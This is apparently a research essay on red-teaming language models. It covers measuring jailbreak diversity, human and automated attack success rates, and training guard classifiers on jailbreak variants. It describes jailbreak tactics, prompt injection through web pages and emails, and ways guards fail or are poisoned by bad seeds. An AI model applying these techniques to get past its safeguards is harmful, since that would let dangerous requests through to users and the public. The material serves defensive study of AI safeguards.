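Self-BLEU measures only wording, so it can rate many versions of one trick as diverse. The messages "Which guest did it, Inspector, now that you can talk?" and "Pour yourself a port and tell me whose fingerprints were on the candlestick" both address the retired detective but share no two-word sequence. Conversely, two messages that differ only in whether the answer should be in Latin or backwards would count as near-copies, even though they use different strategies.

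Other automatic scores don't solve this. Samvelyan and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context and is higher for more similar texts. Their filter against near-copies, which nearly halved Self-BLEU, lowered BERTScore only from 0.83 to 0.74. BERTScore can detect paraphrases, but it doesn't separate similarity in strategy from similarity in subject or style. Xu and colleagues rated the diversity of attack methods by how many variants each produces for one goal, with more than 100 counting as high, but those variants can all use the same strategy.

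The alternative is to label the tactics and count them. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, did this in 2024 with attacks written by professional red-teamers. Each attacker chose the main tactic of a successful attack from a list of seven, such as obfuscation or request framing. Of the 211 successful attacks on one defence, 111 used the same tactic. A set like this can be summarised by the effective number of tactics,

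N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₇²)

where each s is the share of attacks that used a given tactic. N is 7 if all seven are equally common and 1 if only one occurs. It comes to 3.0 for those 211 attacks and 4.2 for the 124 that succeeded against another defence, so the smaller set was the more varied one. However many times somebody rewords the attacks, N stays the same.

Tactic counts are a good check for repetition but a poor one for novelty. Li and colleagues' attackers could record only one tactic per attack, though many attacks combined several. The "request framing" label covers fictional, urgent and emotional scenarios, which another list might count as three tactics. A labeller would also have to put any new tactic under one of the existing seven.

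### People and programs

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people could break defences that had resisted automated attacks. They tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. The defences were representation rerouting (RR); the related Cygnet; latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal processing; and DeRTa, which trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful reply.

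The attackers were experienced, and most had tested at least three leading language models before release. Each had up to 30 minutes per behaviour and could hold a conversation with the model. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o made a final check of the successes that reviewers approved. Li and colleagues compared the results with six automated attacks, including PAIR and GPTFuzzer, all of which used a single message.

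| Defence | Best automated attack | At least one of the automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

Human attackers had success rates above 70% against three of the four defences. No single automated attack had reached 10% against LAT or Cygnet. The automated results for Cygnet are less reliable because they come from its developers' own paper, as Li and colleagues couldn't run the attacks on a closed system. Still, Cygnet looked safer than RR against automated attacks but was easier for people to break. Automated tests may therefore rank defences in the wrong order as well as underestimate the danger.

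The experiment doesn't separate human skill from the advantage of having several turns. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, while the programs had only one. But two of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals, which the people lacked. Li and colleagues warn against treating the table as a direct comparison, and note that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more.

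Scale AI's *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* describes a fairer comparison, in which language models attacked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, over several turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 93% of behaviours and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 91%, compared with 98% for human red-teamers. Most of the gap between programs and people disappeared once the programs could hold a conversation. The programs still relied on people for ideas, since Scale AI gave them strategies drawn from its human red-teamers' experience. All three rates are close to 100%, so even a large difference in skill would hardly show on a target this easy.

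GPT-Red has since beaten human competitors at prompt injection, so the old rule that people beat programs no longer holds in general.

### Minutes and dollars

If experts eventually break every system, each has an ASR of 100%, and the rate can't show which is safer. AISI therefore measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours for another. They reused a publicly known weakness against the first system but had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second, although the finished attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would have taken far longer.

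These times vary greatly between kinds of request even within one product, so a single time for a whole model would hide the difference. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) reported that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. He attributed the improvements mainly to companies' targeted investment in safeguards. The gap between kinds of request fits this explanation, because developers have concentrated on biology.

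Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know. If somebody published the jailbreak that took 7 hours to develop, the next attacker might need only minutes, though the system would be no weaker. Average times for successful attacks can also mislead because they leave out everyone who ran out of time, so a defence that stops all but the quickest attacks can appear quick to break. In Li and colleagues' experiment, successful attacks on RR took 13.9 minutes on average and those on LAT took 17.3, although people broke RR less often.

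FAR.AI measures cost instead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated what an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, the estimate for a jailbreak that worked across every domain was $58 on Grok 4.5 ($24 for cyber attacks alone) and less than $300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it put the price for those models above $14,000.

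The last figure expresses a failed search in dollars, so it has the same limits as any failed search. If the 1,500 attacks that FAR.AI tried on each model were a random sample of everything its software could produce, up to 0.2% of the rest could still be universal jailbreaks, by the rule of three. That bound doesn't cover attacks the software can't produce, and FAR.AI found that human expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models. AISI's experts invent new attacks when the known ones fail, so their success against every system they had tested by December 2025 doesn't conflict with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreaks in two newer models.

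## Combining discovery with variation

Peng and colleagues generated their variants with fairly simple prompting. They suggested, but didn't test, that stronger automated red-teaming and better proliferation could make rapid response more robust, especially against altered forms of known attacks. This is plausible because a search can find a strategy before any attacker uses it, and proliferation can then help train a guard to recognise that strategy when it is reworded or applied to other behaviours.

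### Four hundred cells out of a thousand

Suppose, for illustration, that exactly 10 strategies work on the publisher's chatbot and that it has 100 secrets to keep, such as the murderer's name and the novel's last line. Pairing every strategy with every secret gives a grid of 1,000 cells.

If the publisher waits until a reader uses the retired detective jailbreak and then proliferates it across all the secrets, it gets examples for 100 cells. If it searches before release and finds one success with each of 4 strategies, it gets examples for 4 cells, and varying those successes across all the secrets increases that to 400.

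Even if the publisher wrote a thousand variants for each of these cells, it would still cover only 400 cells. The other 600 belong to the 6 strategies that the search missed, and each strategy that a later search finds will add 100 cells.

The gap matters more when attackers often use unfamiliar strategies. Suppose the retrained guard lets through 2% of attacks in the covered cells and 80% in the others. If attackers spread their attempts evenly over the grid, 49% succeed. If 95% of attempts use the 4 familiar strategies, only about 6% succeed. But a reader who tries one strategy after another needs at most five tries to reach one that the retraining didn't cover.

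A real guard might do somewhat better, because training on some strategies can help a little with others, as it did for Ming and colleagues' commercial guard. But attackers can also combine strategies, and only 6 of the 45 possible pairs of the 10 strategies are made up entirely of the 4 known ones. A real publisher also wouldn't know that there were 10 strategies, so it could count the 400 covered cells but not the uncovered ones.

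### Varying what a search has found

Programs wrote many of the "observed" jailbreaks in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, since PAIR and Crescendo both use an attacker model. The guard did much better when it trained on variants of these jailbreaks than when it trained on repeated copies of them. This is good evidence that variation adds something to a set of seeds. But every strategy in the benchmark had a seed, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a search misses some strategies.

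Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the prompts found by a search, without proliferating them, and a new search still reached a success rate of 39%. Training on variants of those prompts as well might have lowered that rate, but they didn't test this.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a larger test in which people searched for the attacks. The company took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an early version of its guard and split them in half by date. It then trained a guard on variants generated from the earlier half. The attack success rate (ASR) on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, or from about 880 successful prompts to about 42 if the halves were equal.

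Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, since a real guard has to learn from past attacks and face later ones. But people wrote the later prompts to attack the old guard, so nobody had adapted them to the retrained one. The same people may also have used the same tricks in both halves. Anthropic gave no result for a guard trained on the earlier prompts without variants, so the improvement could come mostly from the thousands of human attempts.

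### Starting from users' jailbreaks

A search can also begin with attacks that people have already used. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) collected jailbreaks from two public sets of conversations between users and chatbots, broke them into tactics and recombined the tactics into new attacks.

The researchers first sent messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged to a lightly safety-trained model. They kept only the messages that drew a harmful reply, which removed most of the plain requests and left about 16,850. After reading around 200 of these, they defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then reduced each message to its plain request and listed the tactics in it, including any that the researchers hadn't defined. This produced 105,438 examples of tactics, which a clustering program grouped into 5,688 kinds.

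A tactic here is smaller than a strategy. The average message contained about six tactics, and some tactics were only rules about the format of the reply, so the 5,688 kinds are not 5,688 separate ways of breaking a model. The number of kinds also depends on how many messages the researchers analysed. They found only 162 kinds in attacks written by PAIR, but they used 400 PAIR prompts, and the sample that contained 5,688 kinds had about 42 times as many messages. Comparing the PAIR prompts with a sample of similar size is more informative, and 500 prompts from the crowdworker attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected contained only 66 kinds.

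To write a new attack, the program picks several tactics at random and has an attacker model, such as Mixtral 8x7B, apply them to a plain harmful request. Two filters then discard attacks that have drifted from the request or become harmless. Peng and colleagues' procedure had no such filters, and many of its variants were off-topic or harmless.

The program was about as good as PAIR at finding one successful attack per request. It succeeded on 93.1% of requests against Vicuna 7B and 79.9% against GPT-4, compared with 94.3% and 78.6% for PAIR. The program was better at finding several attacks. Jiang and colleagues measured how often each method found at least one, two, three, four and five different successful attacks among 30 candidates, then averaged the five percentages. A method that always finds exactly one attack would score 20%.

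| Target model | Recombined tactics | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 88.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4 | 60.1% | 44.9% |

According to the paper's summary, its method finds up to 4.5 times as many different successful attacks as other methods. That figure matches the comparison with AutoDAN, an older method that scored 19.4% on Vicuna because it almost never found a second attack. The new method's lead over PAIR is smaller but more meaningful.

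Jiang and colleagues then used the tactics to build a training set of 262,000 prompts with replies. It contains harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions together with different parts of this set:

| Safety examples in the training data | ASR, plain requests | ASR, disguised requests from the same program | ASR, human-written templates | Refusals of harmless disguised requests |
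|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

The model trained only on plain requests still answered more than half of the disguised ones, and the model trained only on disguised requests answered a fifth of the plain ones. When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that used a disguise, because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. Ming and colleagues later dealt with the same problem in their commercial guard by applying each disguise to harmless requests too.

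The model trained on all four kinds did eight times worse on human-written templates than on new attacks from the program that supplied its training data. A low ASR on a program's own attacks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle attacks from other sources. Training on the recombined tactics still reduced the ASR on human-written templates from 66% to 14%, though some of these tactics may have come from similar templates, since people often copy popular jailbreaks into their chats. This reduction gives some support to the hypothesis that new jailbreaks recombine old skills, but it doesn't show that recombining tactics trains a model better than rewording the jailbreaks in the chats would.

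### Training attacker and target in turn

A developer can also repeat the process, so that the attacker model has to find new attacks each time the target model improves. In 2023, Ge and colleagues presented MART, which retrains an attacker model and a target model in turn. In the publisher's example, the first round would train the chatbot to resist 4 strategies. The attacker model would then receive little reward for using them again, so further training would favour any of the other 6 that it tried.

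GPT-Red, an attacker described by Wallace and colleagues in 2026, trains alongside the models it attacks. According to OpenAI, each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. The attacker receives a reward for causing a valid failure. The defending models receive a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so they can't do well by refusing everything.

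This kind of training uses mode collapse. If the attacker writes many versions of one trick, the target can learn from them to resist it, and the attacker's training then favors a different trick. The process therefore combines discovery and variation without a separate step for either.

Training an attacker and a target together can fail if they learn at very different speeds. If the target improves too quickly, all the attacks fail and the attacker has nothing to learn from. If training uses only the latest attacks, the target may forget how to resist earlier ones. Training against several targets, as OpenAI did, or keeping examples from every round, as Ming and colleagues did, should make these failures less likely.

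The Hacker News (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained against GPT-Red, failed on a direct prompt-injection benchmark one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model four months earlier. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, let alone from training both sides together.

Researchers have compared parts of these combined systems with simpler methods, but important comparisons are missing:

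| Arrangement | What a test has shown | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Varying attacks already found | Training on variants works better than repeating the attacks (Peng and colleagues) | Whether it beats spending the same effort on more searching |
| Recombining users' tactics | It finds more different attacks per request than PAIR (Jiang and colleagues) | Whether it trains a model better than rewording users' jailbreaks |
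| Training attacker and target together | Attacks stay varied for longer than against a fixed target (Tava, one run of each) | Whether the target becomes safer than one trained on a fixed set of attacks and their variants |

Researchers could test this directly by giving three copies of a guard the same computing budget. One would train on the results of a search, another on variants of a few observed jailbreaks, and the third on variants of what a shorter search had found. The researchers would then attack all three with strategies absent from the training data and run a new search against each. I expect the combined method to win if the shorter search still finds most of the strategies, and to lose if it misses many.

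### Anthropic's guards

Anthropic has used proliferation since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These protections are for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At first, they covered only biological weapons.

The guards are Constitutional Classifiers, the type that Sharma and colleagues had tested earlier that year. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's staff write a "constitution" that describes prohibited uses, acceptable uses that touch on the same dangers, and clearly acceptable uses. A language model generates example prompts and replies of each kind, and the company trains the guard on them. The company can therefore train the first version of a guard without jailbreaks from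 real attackers.

Anthropic looks for jailbreaks in use by checking conversations with slower classifiers and hiring companies to watch public forums and black markets. It also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Its staff rank each discovery by severity and reinforce the guard within days or weeks. Anthropic says proliferation is one way to reinforce the guard after a discovery, and the main measurement supporting this account of its practice is the fall from 11% to 0.53%. In May 2025, the company said it had started using automated red-teaming to improve the guards, but it gave no results.

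Discovering jailbreaks can take people a lot of work. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past a research version of the guard on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four of them got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours.

Some newly discovered attacks require a new kind of guard rather than more training data. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its reply so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. The older system checked replies without their prompts, so training its classifier on variants of a disguised reply wouldn't have helped much. The new guard reads the prompt and the reply together.

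The first stage of the two-stage guard of 2026 is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the target model computes while it writes. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The whole guard uses 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation. In about 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers made some 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found no universal jailbreak.

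The older system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be 12% if the attempts were independent. The new guard is probably stronger, but the count alone is weak evidence of that.

People again did most of the searching, and Cunningham and colleagues list automated red-teaming as a future way to improve the training data. One reason to use it is that participants in their reward programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the guard, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools.

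A case from June 2026 shows rapid response under unusual pressure. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past the guard on Claude Fable 5 and led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new classifier over the next two weeks that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic didn't say whether it had trained the classifier on generated variants. The bypass was minor, since every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

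### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI has described a process that relies more on machine discovery. In December 2025, it said that the attacker it had trained against its browser agent had found a new class of prompt injections, and that it had already retrained the agent in response and released the new version to all users of the browser. The company concentrates this training on attacks that still work.

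Records of successful attacks also help OpenAI improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. If staff see outsiders using a new technique, they can have the automated attacker imitate it and then train the agent against the results. The process can therefore start with either an internal search or an observed attack.

OpenAI has described what it does but published no ASR from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked. The attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. This probably helps it find weaknesses sooner, but it may also lead it to attacks that nobody outside would find, while simpler ones remain.

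OpenAI also uses discoveries made outside the company. In an account of its work with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI said it had improved its monitoring by testing it against universal jailbreaks that the institute had found by hand and with automated attacks. It didn't report a measured result for this either.

### What a bad seed does

The main objection to combining the methods is that variation multiplies any mistakes in the seed. A judge's false alarm on a single message normally does little harm, but if a developer generates a thousand variants of that message and labels them all as jailbreaks, the mislabeled messages become a substantial part of the guard's training data.

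An internal search against a strong model is especially likely to produce bad seeds, because real successes are rare. If only 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, even a fairly accurate judge might flag 209, of which only 9 are real successes. Generating a thousand variants of each would produce 209,000 training examples, 200,000 of them based on failed attacks.

Many of those examples would still be harmful requests, and so useful, because the attacker model receives a forbidden behaviour to put into each variant. Others would keep the seed's innocent subject or style without the harmful request, and would teach the guard to block harmless messages. A person should therefore read the 209 flagged exchanges before the program generates variants from them, because checking the variants afterwards would take far longer.

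Attackers can also supply bad seeds deliberately. Using a research copy of a rapid-response system, Huang and colleagues showed in June 2026 that attackers who controlled a small share of the seeds could corrupt the resulting guard.

This is a good reason to prefer seeds from the developer's own search, since no outsider has written them. The advantage disappears if the search starts from users' chats or public jailbreak collections, as WildTeaming's did. A developer would then need to screen those sources as carefully as any observed attack.

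In-house seeds reflect the habits of one attacker model, may exploit the judge's quirks instead of the target model's weaknesses, and may have little in common with what attackers try. Jailbreaks from users are better evidence of real attacks, although the developer sees only those that its monitoring catches. Jailbreaks that outsiders submit for a reward fall between these two sources. The developer usually knows who sent them and can ask how they work, but a submission can still contain something harmful to the guard.

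I think a developer should use both the attacks its own search finds and the seeds it gets from users, but treat them differently. It could vary its own attacks freely after checking that they worked. For seeds from users, it could limit how many come from one person or group, read a sample of the variants, and compare the new guard with the old one on harmless messages on many subjects. That comparison would also catch honest mistakes, though it can still miss an error that affects only a subject the test leaves out.

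### False refusals, computing and delay

Training a guard on more variants can make it flag too many harmless questions about a whole subject. When Anthropic trained its guard on variants from the earlier half of its red-teaming data, the guard's false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company expected that more examples of harmless advanced biology would correct most of this increase, but it gave no measurement.

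The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic accepts some of these errors on purpose, blocking what it calls a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, but later changed the biology classifier to block, by its own account, many fewer harmless requests. The number of harmless requests blocked therefore depends on where a company sets its threshold as well as on how it generates training data.

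The steps need very different amounts of computing power. Training an attacker such as GPT-Red takes an enormous amount, although a developer can reuse the attacker on many models. Variation takes much less. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it. The guard runs on every conversation, so even a little extra computing per message adds up. Sharma and colleagues' original system increased the computing needed to run the model by 23%, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues worked so hard on efficiency.

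Generating variants faster would hardly shorten the delay in fixing a jailbreak, since producing a new classifier takes only a few hours. Most of the delay comes from noticing the jailbreak, deciding what to do and releasing the update. The release alone can take days, and Anthropic says that adjusting its guards often takes between 1 and 10 days altogether. Fixing a weakness that requires a new kind of guard can take weeks or months.

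Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, to decide which ones need the fastest response. The scale considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum may therefore be more urgent than a stronger one that only its discoverer can use.

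Any delay is a problem if the first success could cause a disaster. In 2025, Anthropic forecast that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its ASL-3 models would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days, or about 36 to 73 days a year. The company considered that acceptable because it expected anyone building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and the jailbreak would probably stop working before they finished.

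That argument depends heavily on how people would use the model. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without further help, so a single day could be enough. A secret jailbreak could also work for longer, because the company can't generate variants of an attack it has never seen. For harms of this kind, a developer has to find and vary as many attacks as it can before release, and needs a guard that also blocks some strategies missing from its training data.
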